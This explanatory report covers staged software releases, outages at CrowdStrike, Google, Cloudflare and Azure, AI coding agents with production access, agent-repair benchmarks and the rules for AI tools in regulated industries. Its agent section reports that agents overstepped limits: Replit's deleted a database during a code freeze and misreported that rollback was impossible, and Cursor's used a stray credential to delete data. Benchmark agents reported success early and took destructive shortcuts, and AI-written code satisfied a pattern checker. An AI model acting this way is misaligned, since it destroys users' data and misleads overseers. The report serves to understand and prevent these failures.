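None of the operators in the following outages reported that AI had written or made the faulty change. In the first two, engineers had released the defective code in stages, and it did no harm until new data reached it everywhere at once.

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs partly inside the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends it files describing suspicious behaviour to look for. On 19 July 2024, one such file made more than 8 million Windows systems crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

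CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the defect to a miscount. The definition for this type of file listed 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Every earlier file, including those used in the tests, had a wildcard in the 21st position. Because a wildcard accepts any value, the program did not need to read the missing input. The July file required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its list. The validator should have rejected the file, but it was also built for 21 inputs.

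CrowdStrike released Falcon's code to its own staff first, then to early adopters, then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The code with the miscount had gone through this process that February, but CrowdStrike did not release the data files in stages. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the success of earlier files among the reasons for releasing the new ones. None of the four earlier files used the 21st input, so their success was no evidence that it worked.

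CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed, and it was 29 July before about 99% of the usual number were back online. A canary release to a few dozen computers would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because a machine crashed the next time it checked the relevant kind of activity. CrowdStrike now sends these files to successively larger groups, waiting after each, and lets customers decide when and where to accept them. The program now also checks the length of the list before reading it.

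Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 followed a similar course. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's full incident report. On 29 May, Google had added a new check to Service Control, the program that decides whether each request to its cloud services has permission and is within its quota. The new code went out region by region, but it ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet. Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields was added, by an automated quota update according to Google's early status updates. The policy was copied worldwide within seconds, and the blank fields crashed the new code in every region.

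Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Their off switch for this part of the program, which they call a "red button", took about 25 minutes to prepare and 40 to reach every region. In the largest regions, the restarting copies of Service Control then overloaded their shared database because they didn't space out their attempts. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a collection of Google's status updates, puts the main outage at three hours. The last service recovered after seven and a half hours.

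Google concluded that a feature flag would have allowed it to catch the fault in staging, but that depends on when the blank policy arrived. If the flag had still been off, turning it on for internal projects would have crashed only those projects. If engineers had already turned it on everywhere, the policy would have caused the same outage. The more dependable fix, also on Google's list, is to spread this kind of data in increments, with enough time between them to notice problems. Google also promised that new code in critical programs would start with its flag off, and that Service Control would let requests through if one of its checks failed.

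### A file that reached every machine

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visit to a website comes from a person or a bot. A database query produces a list of the traits the model should consider, and Cloudflare used to send the new list to its whole network every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change to the database's permissions made the query return duplicates. The list normally had about 60 entries, but the duplicates pushed it past the 200-entry limit of the program that read it. The program crashed, and customers' websites went down.

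Engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, so at first only part of the database produced bad lists. The network failed when it received a bad list and recovered when it received a good one. Cloudflare (2025) reports that this pattern, along with the coincidental failure of a status page hosted elsewhere, made engineers suspect an attack. The cause was harder to find because the change to the database was staged but the list it produced was not. Three hours after the first errors, engineers stopped new lists from going out, sent out an older one and restarted the affected program.

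Less than three weeks later, another instant settings change took down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. The company had been hurrying to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw.

Speed is the best argument for exempting data and settings from staged release. Attackers adapt quickly, and a filter held for a day at each stage leaves most customers unprotected in the meantime. But stages can be short when the likely faults are severe. If a list crashes every machine that reads it, a canary release will reveal the fault within minutes. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

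Cloudflare has since built a tool called Snapstone, which packages a change to settings or data, releases it gradually and reverses it if measurements worsen. A program that cannot read a new list now keeps using the old one. Cloudflare (2026) claims that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That seems likely for a repeat of the same fault, but nobody outside the company has tested the claim.

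### When rollback does not restore what was lost

While this work was under way, a change made as part of the same safety programme caused a third outage at Cloudflare. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to the internet so that traffic can reach them. Staff had been removing these blocks by hand when customers asked, and engineers wrote an automatic task to do it instead.

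The task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent the name of the filter for them without a value (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The receiving program treated this as a request for all blocks, and the task began to delete them. Cloudflare's tests covered a customer removing a block, but not the task acting on its own, and the stand-in data in its test environment did not reveal the problem.

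The task withdrew the blocks one after another, which limited the damage. Between 17:56 and 18:46 UTC it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306, or roughly 22 a minute. At that rate it would have needed more than three hours to finish. But it did not work as a staged release, because nothing compared results or paused between steps. An engineer found the task and shut it down. An automatic limit, such as 50 withdrawals, would have stopped it in under three minutes.

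Stopping the task did not bring the blocks back. Many customers could restore their own by switching them on again in Cloudflare's control panel. The task had also deleted the records linking about 300 blocks to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to send new settings to every machine on the network to restore these. The last blocks returned at 23:03. (Cloudflare says the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline adds up to 5 hours and 7 minutes.) The company planned to keep snapshots of these settings that it could quickly restore, and to add a circuit breaker to halt changes that happen too fast or too widely.

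Rolling back a release restores the program, but it does not restore deleted records, recall an email or return money that a bank has sent twice. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* makes this point about AI agents and recommends planning compensating actions for anything with outside consequences. For duplicate payments, that means reclaiming each one, which may fail if the recipient has spent the money. A 1% canary release still helps, since 10,000 duplicates are easier to reclaim than a million, but the release needs to stop after the first few duplicates.

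Engineers can often make a change reversible by splitting it into steps. To replace a database column, they add the new one, write to both for several weeks, and delete the old one only when they no longer expect to need it. A program can also mark records as deleted but keep them for a month. Both methods require extra storage, and keeping deleted records may conflict with a legal duty to erase them.

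### Updates that resumed together

The Azure gateway failure of 30 September 2026 began with a staged release. Microsoft normally updates its gateways gradually and checks their health before continuing, but after a temporary pause expired, many updates resumed without the usual spacing between stages.

The waiting step also failed, because the health check passed gateways that had not yet recovered their settings. A wait protects users only if the check at the end tests what users need, in this case whether traffic can get through.

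Engineers paused the updates 75 minutes after the trouble began, but the control service that supplies the gateways' settings stayed overloaded. At 23:55 UTC they linked the overload to an earlier change that had slowed each request. They reversed that change in one region first, checked the result, and finished rolling it back everywhere an hour after they started.

Microsoft planned to make paused updates resume in stages by October 2026. Better health checks are not due until March 2027, and stronger overload protection not until June, so the same weaknesses may remain for months after the company understood them.

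### Faults that pass every stage

A staged release can reveal a defect only if something triggers the defect during the release. If the triggering conditions arise at random once every 90 days on average, a one-day canary release has about a 1% chance of encountering them, and a week-long one about 7%. The Microsoft 365 defect passed weeks of gradual release for this reason. Reverting to the last-known-good version does not help against such a fault, because after three months without trouble everybody considers the faulty version good.

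Engineers can predict some triggers and delay the full release until they have occurred. The bank could keep its change in the canary until payday has passed. But a company can't hold every change for a month, and the delay only helps if someone knows that payday matters.

Interactions between changes are harder to catch. Suppose the bank has a million customers and two changes in canaries at the same time, each with its own random 1% of customers. Only about 100 customers would have both changes, so if the changes are harmful only together, neither canary is likely to show a problem. When each change reaches half of all customers, a quarter of all customers would have both. The bank could put the same 1% in every canary to expose interactions early, but those customers would suffer more failures than anyone else, and engineers would have more possible causes to check for each failure.

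The Azure incident was an interaction of this kind, since the change that slowed the control service had caused no reported outage by itself.

Releasing one change at a time would avoid most of this, but it is difficult at high volume. Cloudflare released updates to the service that runs customers' programs more than 50 times in one week, and the releases often overlapped. A team making 50 releases a week without overlap could give each about 3.4 hours. In that time, a 1% canary at the bank would handle 1,400 payments, enough to detect a tenfold rise in a 0.1% failure rate but not a fivefold one. If AI doubled the number of releases, each canary would handle only 700 payments, too few to detect even the tenfold rise reliably. The bank could enlarge its canaries, which would expose more customers, or let releases overlap. It could also bundle several changes into one release, but engineers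 would then be unsure which change to undo.

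## AI agents with access to running systems

Tests, review and staged release stop faulty code because code must pass through them to reach production. A command sent straight to a running system skips all three. An engineer with the right credentials, or an AI agent using them, can delete a database in seconds.

An agent receives a task in ordinary language and works on it in a loop. A language model proposes a command, and a surrounding program, the harness, runs it and returns the output to the model, which proposes the next one. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is finished. Depending on its settings, the harness requires confirmation from a person for every command, only the risky ones, or none.

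A system that receives a command checks the credentials sent with it. These usually belong to a person or an automated service, so the system may not be able to detect that an AI agent is using them, and it has no record of the task the agent was given.

If the bank's on-call engineer asks an agent to clear the stuck transfers on payday, the agent could silence the alarm without rolling back the change. It could use her credentials to release all the transfers without a fraud check, or to delete the queue that holds them.

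### The Kiro incident at AWS

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an interruption in Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. The newspaper's sources said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

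Amazon blames user error. In a statement to The Stack, it called the cause "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It says the engineer's role (the set of permissions attached to a login) was misconfigured, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says the fault affected one service in one region and that no customer asked about it.

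These accounts are compatible, because the newspaper's sources explain why the deletion happened and Amazon explains what made it possible. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but might not have. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rate for work done with or without them.

The same safeguards were also missing in both accounts. Amazon says the role was too broad. The Financial Times reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. A narrower role or a second approval would probably have stopped the deletion, whether Kiro or the engineer had proposed it.

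Amazon adds that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise. Somebody therefore either approved the deletion or had configured Kiro to act without approval, and Amazon has not said which. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set an 80% goal for weekly use of Kiro, which gave engineers a reason to use it for work they might otherwise have done themselves.

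A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times about a second outage, which reportedly involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", though The Decoder also quotes a narrower denial, that the event did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

### Three deleted databases

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs software for its customers. In July 2025, the agent deleted customer Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin had told it to show him all proposed changes first (SFist, 2025). After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025).

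In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata describes how he lost the production systems of DataTalks.Club, his site for online courses, in February 2026 while using Claude Code to set up a different website. He was using Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform behaved as though nothing existed and began to build duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

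He then copied over his old Terraform folder. He did not notice the agent unpack it and replace the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems. The agent proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, saying that would be cleaner than deleting items one at a time. This sounded logical to him, so he let it continue. The command deleted two and a half years of coursework, along with the automatic snapshots. AWS found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

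In the third case, the agent used a credential that nobody had meant to give it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental companies, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem in the company's test environment. The agent searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the production database and its backups.

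People arrived to collect cars from Crane's customers, who had no record of the bookings. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data, which it had done by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

Replit's agent and Cursor's both produced apologetic explanations, and Crane treats the one he received as a confession. These explanations are poor evidence of what caused the deletions, and the command logs are much better. A model writes its explanation after the event, in reply to a user who has just pointed out the disaster, and it can be wrong, as Replit's agent was about the rollback.

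### How often agents guess

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured something close to a rate for such incidents, which three stories from small companies cannot show. They wrote 69 operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch or rolling back a release, each with one correct action. They worded every task in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how exactly it identified the target, and whether it described a contained system or a shared one. Five combinations of harness and model then carried out the tasks without asking for confirmation.

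The agents changed the wrong thing, or more than they should have, in 27–46% of runs. (The paper's abstract gives 56–68%, but that counts only runs in which the agent acted.) The results depended most on how precisely the instruction identified the target. When the instruction named it exactly, 68% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 9% for the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one".

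Warning the agents that a mistake could spread barely changed how often they acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones. They went too far most often on tasks where the damage would be widest, in 77% of runs on infrastructure tasks and 60% on deployment and traffic tasks, compared with at most 38% on other tasks.

Most of these instructions were deliberately vague, and the models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates are probably higher than a careful team with a stronger model would see. Behavior also depends on the harness. One OpenAI model asked the user a question in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own harness, but in only 10.5% in another.

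### Permissions, plans and caps

Replit's customer and PocketOS both had written instructions that should have prevented the deletions. An instruction only influences what the model proposes, but the system that receives a command enforces permissions regardless of the model's reasoning.

PocketOS had created its token, a kind of password for software, only to manage web addresses. Crane says every Railway token had full authority and that users had asked for narrower ones for years. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but the broadest was the easiest to create. Abdelwahab describes most of the narrower tokens as limiting where a token works, not which operations it allows, so one made for production might still have been able to delete the database.

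Temporary credentials would also have helped, because a token that expired after an hour would have been useless by the time the agent found it. But they would not prevent misuse within that hour, and the agent needed only nine seconds.

Narrow permissions fail when the task requires the ability to do damage. The DataTalks.Club agent needed permission to delete because its job was to remove duplicates. Claude had advised the owner to keep the new website in a separate setup, but he combined it with the existing one to save perhaps $5–10 a month. Separation is often the most practical way to narrow permissions, and Replit now separates customers' development and production databases automatically.

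The next safeguard is a plan that a person can read before anything runs. Terraform can list everything it is about to create, change or delete. At DataTalks.Club, the owner stopped the agent the first time because this list showed far more new items than he expected. The later deletion skipped this step because the command was approved automatically.

A plan's accuracy depends on the records used to make it. The first plan was wrong about what existed because the state file was missing. A plan can also be accurate but unreadable. The PocketOS command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, which would mean nothing to most reviewers. "Delete the production database, which is in use" would have been much clearer. The software also has to run exactly the plan that somebody approved. The DataTalks.Club agent started by removing items one at a time, then switched to destroying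 everything when it got stuck, so approval of the first method should not have covered the second.

A cap on the number of objects one action may affect needs less judgment. A limit of three deletions would have blocked the `terraform destroy` command that removed a database, a private network, load balancers and more. It would not have protected PocketOS, which lost a single volume. An "environment" may count as one object but contain dozens, so the cap has to count the contents. An agent can also send many small commands, so the cap should apply to a period of time as well. In February 2026, a faulty task at Cloudflare similarly withdrew address blocks one after another.

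### Approval by habit

When an agent asks a person to approve each command, people stop reading the requests, so the arrangement is less safe than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

In a test, Anthropic showed a dangerous command to 1,053 testers as they worked, and only 143 of them (13.6%) blocked it, according to the website Hyrax. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. A classifier, a model that judges whether each command is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands.

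Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. Testers may also care less about a test session than an engineer does about her own bank's database. But the decline within a session fits earlier findings on automation, and it is hard to explain if people were reading each request. The classifier still missed one in nine dangerous commands, and it may tend to make the same mistakes as the model that proposed the command if the two are similar.

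Hyrax also reports that users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single prompts. Users may read plans more carefully, or a plan may contain more to disagree with. Either way, it makes sense for agents to ask for approval rarely and about something substantial. If an agent runs 200 commands a day and two are irreversible, a person can properly review those two but not all 200.

For those two, a second person's approval is a stronger check than the user's own, because the user has already accepted the agent's reasoning, as the owner of DataTalks.Club had. But the second person needs to know the system. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a "peer" under its new rule, or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

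The approval also has to come through a channel that the agent cannot use. Crane suggests making users type the name of the volume before deleting it, but an agent can do that too. A request sent to a colleague's phone is better, but the colleague may not answer at three in the morning. Companies therefore usually keep an emergency bypass, which an agent with the engineer's credentials may also be able to use.

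### Deletion protection and backups

Deletion protection either blocks a delete command until somebody switches the protection off or delays the deletion so that somebody can cancel it. Railway already had a 48-hour delay, but only for deletions made in its web dashboard. It deleted the volume immediately when software sent the request directly, as the agent did. Railway has since extended the delay to direct requests.

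A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. The loss of a live database is obvious within minutes, but the loss of records that a bank uses once a quarter may not be. The owner of DataTalks.Club turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and acknowledges that a command can remove either one. An agent with full permissions could therefore switch off the protection as part of its task. Deletion protection also doesn't stop a command that overwrites every row without deleting the database.

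After that, only backups remain. At PocketOS they were on the same volume as the data, and at DataTalks.Club the snapshots were deleted along with the database. Both companies got their data back from another copy, which they had not planned on. The provider held it where the customer, and therefore the agent, could not reach it.

The owner of DataTalks.Club now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, software restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a simple query on it. This is a good test of whether a restore works, though a query that counts rows in one table would not reveal damage to another. He is also considering a separate AWS account for production, because an agent that controls the whole account could delete the extra backups.

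Backups also lack any data recorded after they were made. DataTalks.Club made its snapshot at 2 a.m. and lost its database at about 11 p.m. At a bank with a million payments a day, spread evenly, the same 21-hour gap would include 875,000 payments. Banks therefore copy each transaction to a second site as it happens, but this process also copies deletions, so they need older copies as well.

### How well agents repair systems

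The access that makes agents dangerous also lets them repair systems. In several benchmarks from 2026, agents must repair a live system that has been deliberately broken, and the best agents now succeed more often than they fail. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired between 40% and 78.5% of failures, depending on the agent and model. In *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents had full administrative rights on 12 tasks, and the best one completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

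*Incident-Arena*, by Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), has stricter checks than most, and its best result was lower, at 64.3%. An agent passes only if the service stays healthy under continued traffic, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the fault, and the agent has changed nothing outside its permitted scope. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents on a continuously running system, found much worse results. Its best agent fully resolved one of 57 faults with one model and two of 59 with another, though neither model was among the strongest available.

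Agents often made the right repair and still failed. In 55% of the trials that Fu and colleagues could analyse, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but 41% of those trials did not pass. In about half of these failures, the agent reported success before the system had recovered, for example while a backlog was still draining. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, often because it kept making changes, for example to a connection limit it had already set correctly. Giving the models more time to reason raised the pass rate only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

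Gao and colleagues found a similar gap between getting a service running and finishing the job. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards, though the cleanup checks came from only two tasks. Some agents took destructive shortcuts. One wiped a database server to force it to rejoin its group, and another disabled a security program on seven machines to get past a single faulty rule.

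An agent can do damage even while looking for the cause of a fault. In one task, opening a broken database before copying its log could erase the information needed to recover it, and 13 of the 18 agent configurations made this mistake at least once. An agent that is only investigating should therefore work on a copy where it can.

### Whether agents shorten outages

The best argument for giving agents access is speed. In Incident-Arena, agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. Engineers needed three hours to find the cause of the West US outage and begin to reverse it. A regional outage is much larger than a benchmark fault, so the comparison is unfair. Good field data on recovery times with and without agents seem to be lacking.

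A rough calculation shows that rare long outages can cancel the time an agent saves. Suppose an engineer takes 60 minutes to end a typical outage. An agent tries first, takes 10 minutes, and succeeds 64% of the time. If it fails, the engineer starts from the beginning. The average outage then lasts about 32 minutes (10 + 0.36 × 60), which is 28 minutes shorter than with the engineer alone. But if one incident in 50 leads to an extra 24 hours of downtime, as at DataTalks.Club, the average rises by about 29 minutes, slightly more than the agent saved.

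An agent that can read logs and measurements but change nothing avoids most of this risk. It may also keep much of the benefit, because in West US the rollback itself took only 41 minutes. Qi and colleagues, cited by Fu and colleagues, found that models chose an invalid recovery action for 40–62% of the incidents the models had diagnosed correctly, which is another reason to leave the repair to a person.

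Advice can still be wrong, as it was in one of Amazon's retail incidents in March 2026, and a wrong diagnosis delays recovery. In SREGym, agents diagnosed between 38% and 73% of failures correctly. A company could test whether agents help with its own outages by giving one read access in a randomly chosen half of its incidents and comparing recovery times.

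## Rules for software in regulated industries

Most companies decide how much testing and review a software change gets. Banks and makers of aircraft, cars and reactors have less choice because standards and laws set part of the procedure. Most of these rules predate AI coding tools, but safety engineers have long faced the similar question of how far to trust a program that helps build another.

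### Trust the tool or check its output

Aircraft makers usually follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard for software that runs on board. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, accepts it as one way to comply with the law, but not the only one, in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification, which means showing that a development tool is fit for a particular use.

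A tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and it replaces, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from a user group for these standards called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, gives the example of a program that turns diagrams into source code for the most critical aircraft software. The program needs no qualification if engineers review the code against the diagrams, but it has to meet all 76 of DO-330's objectives if they skip that review. Similarly, aircraft projects typically don't qualify their compiler, because they test the program it produces.

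The amount of evidence required depends on what kind of mistake the tool can make and how dangerous a failure of the software would be. The table follows a summary by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. A failure of level A software could be catastrophic, while a failure of level D software could cause only a minor problem. TQL-1 is the most demanding grade of tool qualification and TQL-5 is the least.

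| What the tool can do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its results also justify dropping other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, when no other checks are dropped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5 a tool has to meet only 14 objectives, and its user needs no evidence of how the vendor built it.

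IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems in industry, divides tools in much the same way. *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a presentation from the certification company UL Solutions, describes the standard's three classes. T3 tools, such as an optimising compiler, contribute to the code that runs. T2 tools, such as a static analyser, can miss a defect but cannot create one. T1 tools, such as a text editor, neither contribute to the code that runs nor can cause a defect to be missed.

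EL-Sayed criticizes the current edition for not scaling the evidence for T2 and T3 tools to the danger involved. The draft third edition would do so on a scale from 1 to 4, and the level would depend more on whether somebody can catch a tool's mistakes than on which kind of mistakes it makes. For the most critical functions, a tool that can insert errors would need level 4 if nobody had a good way to detect its mistakes, but only level 1 if users could detect them directly in its input or output. For a checking tool, the levels would be 3 and 1.

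Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, a company first asks whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected. If so, the company judges how likely somebody is to prevent or notice the error. If it has high confidence that somebody will, the tool needs no qualification.

### AI as the tool

An AI model that writes code can insert errors, so it belongs with code generators, in T3 or the top row of the table. A text editor that suggests code is no longer in T1. In practice, a team can avoid qualifying the model by having engineers review and test its code, as the standards already require for code that people write. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Otherwise, it wants qualification in proportion to the risk.

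The "fully" requirement is hard to meet when a model can write 500 lines of code in minutes and an engineer needs hours to review them. A team that uses this exemption spends less time writing code but still has to do all the checking.

An AI model that reviews code is harder to use without qualification than one that generates it, although it falls into a lighter qualification class. An engineer can verify generated code by reading and testing it, but to verify an AI reviewer's report that a change has no defects, she has to look for defects herself. The Forum for Aeronautical Software says that independent verification of a checking tool has to include the activity the tool replaces. An unqualified AI reviewer can therefore add warnings to a human review but cannot replace it. The business software firm that began approving some pull requests after only an AI review could not have done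 this with aircraft software without qualifying the reviewer.

Engineers at a US nuclear laboratory set the same limit. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, describe using AI agents to add test cases to a program that simulates tritium, a radioactive fuel for fusion reactors. Idaho National Laboratory's quality plan, which follows the nuclear industry's standard NQA-1, requires an independent human reviewer. Under their framework, no AI agent can fill that role, even one whose only job is to criticise another agent's work. Whoever directs the agent counts as the author, so someone else must review the work.

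One case from Bhave and colleagues supports the rule. An AI agent had to implement a model from a published paper that left out a term for tritium that escapes as radiation damage heals, and the agent left it out too. Automated checks alone did not reveal the omission. People found it through sceptical review and extensive testing. A second agent working from the same paper might well have approved the faulty version. The work took about six hours, compared with four or five days for a similar earlier case, though Bhave and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison.

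In the car industry, *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes using AI for design, coding, testing and review, then classifying each AI tool under ISO 26262 and checking its output with conventional static analysis and code coverage. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes part of such a system, built for AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. This assistant has separate commands to generate, edit and verify code. Developers can run the verification themselves on any code, because the model that wrote the code is poorly suited to deciding whether it needs checking. In a two-week pilot, nine developers used the verification command more than any other.

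The same project also shows how a check can mislead. AI-generated C code scored better on the automated rules than code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written and shipped. However, the checker only searched for patterns in the text and could not track how data moves through a program. The models had also received the same rules in their instructions, and a model can satisfy such a checker by writing the patterns it matches. Zinovyeva and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, do not claim that the AI code was better, and they recommend established analysis tools for production.

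### Qualifying a model that keeps changing

Under IEC 61508, companies have to qualify each new version of a tool that can insert or miss errors. This works for a compiler that changes once a year, but *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that qualification is slow and expensive, while language models change quickly. A vendor can also alter a tool's behaviour without replacing the model, as Anthropic did when it added an instruction to keep answers short.

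Standards also accept a long record of successful use as evidence that a tool is reliable. A compiler can build one up over a decade, but a vendor may replace an AI model after a few months, before it has such a record.

The randomness of AI output is another difficulty. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, argues that AI's probabilistic results fit poorly with a process built on predictability, and concludes that a person has to stay involved until the qualification standard changes. But a tool with random output can still have a measurable error rate. If an AI reviewer caught all of about 300 known defects, a team could use the earlier rule for runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100. The team could repeat the test with the same defects when the vendor released a new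 version, perhaps in an afternoon.

Such a test cannot show how the reviewer handles defects unlike those 300, and if the defects are public, a newer model may have been trained on them. The team would also need to state precisely what the reviewer is supposed to find, because "finds defects" is too vague to test against.

To keep the model from changing, a company could instead run its own copy of one with public weights. The company would then miss the improvements in newer models, which can also matter for safety. At Anthropic, for example, a newer model found a bug that an older one had missed.

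Opinions differ on how useful it is to record the versions of AI tools. A draft 2026 amendment to the European railway software standard emphasises tracking the versions, models and data behind these tools, especially those in the cloud, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* (2026). Bhave and colleagues see little value in full version control, because the same version may not produce the same output twice. They would still record which version contributed to each change. That record seems worth the small effort of keeping it. If a model turns out to mishandle, say, very large numbers, a company with good records can find every change the model wrote.

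Standards bodies are working on more specific rules. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers the use of AI to design safety functions. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would set requirements for this use and for AI that verifies those functions, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the project. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The concept paper that EASA opened for comment in June 2026, aviation's main effort, covers AI that assists or replaces people in flight and other operations. Most of its guidance would not apply to a model that only helped to write conventional code.

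### Banks and insurers

Financial rules regulate software changes and the services they affect, without classifying tools. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation 2022/2554, has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 9 requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their systems in a controlled way. Article 24 requires at least yearly tests of every system that supports a critical or important function, except at the smallest firms. Article 25 lists possible methods, including source code reviews, performance tests and end-to-end tests.

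More detailed rules under the Act require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or make it. Firms also need a procedure for abandoning or reversing a change that goes wrong. These rules apply whether a person or a model wrote the code. However, a bank could have one department use a model to write a change and an independent department use the same model to approve it, in which case both departments might make related mistakes.

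The bank in the running example could comply with all these duties and still release its faulty time limit. It recorded the change, tested it, had a second person approve it and could reverse it. The Act requires tests but cannot specify that the stand-in for the fraud check should respond as slowly as the real one does on payday.

British rules focus on how long a disruption lasts. Since March 2025, banks and insurers have had to be able to keep important services within impact tolerances, which are limits they set themselves on tolerable disruption. Such a rule mainly affects H in the formula for expected harm, so a bank has a reason to invest in rollback even if it never learns whether its AI tools raise or lower p. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, under which named senior managers are accountable for failures in their areas.

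In the United States, bank examiners use a 2024 handbook from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body of federal and state supervisors, on developing, buying and maintaining software. It covers testing and change control but creates no new legal duties. Neither the British approach nor the American handbook requires separate approval for AI-written code. That is defensible while nobody can show that such code fails more often, but supervisors may therefore not collect the data needed to find out.

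### Telephone networks and industrial plants

Binding rules for telecoms providers and power suppliers mostly come from security law. The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states put into national law, requires both to manage security risks when they develop and maintain their systems. British regulations from 2022 require telecoms providers to install security patches within a period appropriate to the severity of the risk.

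Mandatory standards for North America's electricity grid require companies to authorise and document changes to important control systems. For the most critical systems, they must also test changes first where technically feasible. Companies must look for new security patches at least every 35 days. Once they have assessed a patch, they have another 35 days to install it or make a plan to reduce the risk in some other way. The same procedure applies to patches written by AI.

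In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published non-binding joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to test AI systems away from live equipment, keep people responsible for decisions, make sure the plant can run safely if the AI fails, and not let language models make safety decisions. The guidance mainly concerns AI that operates alongside the equipment, so it is more relevant to an agent with access to a control system than to ordinary control software that a model helped to write.

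### What the EU AI Act covers

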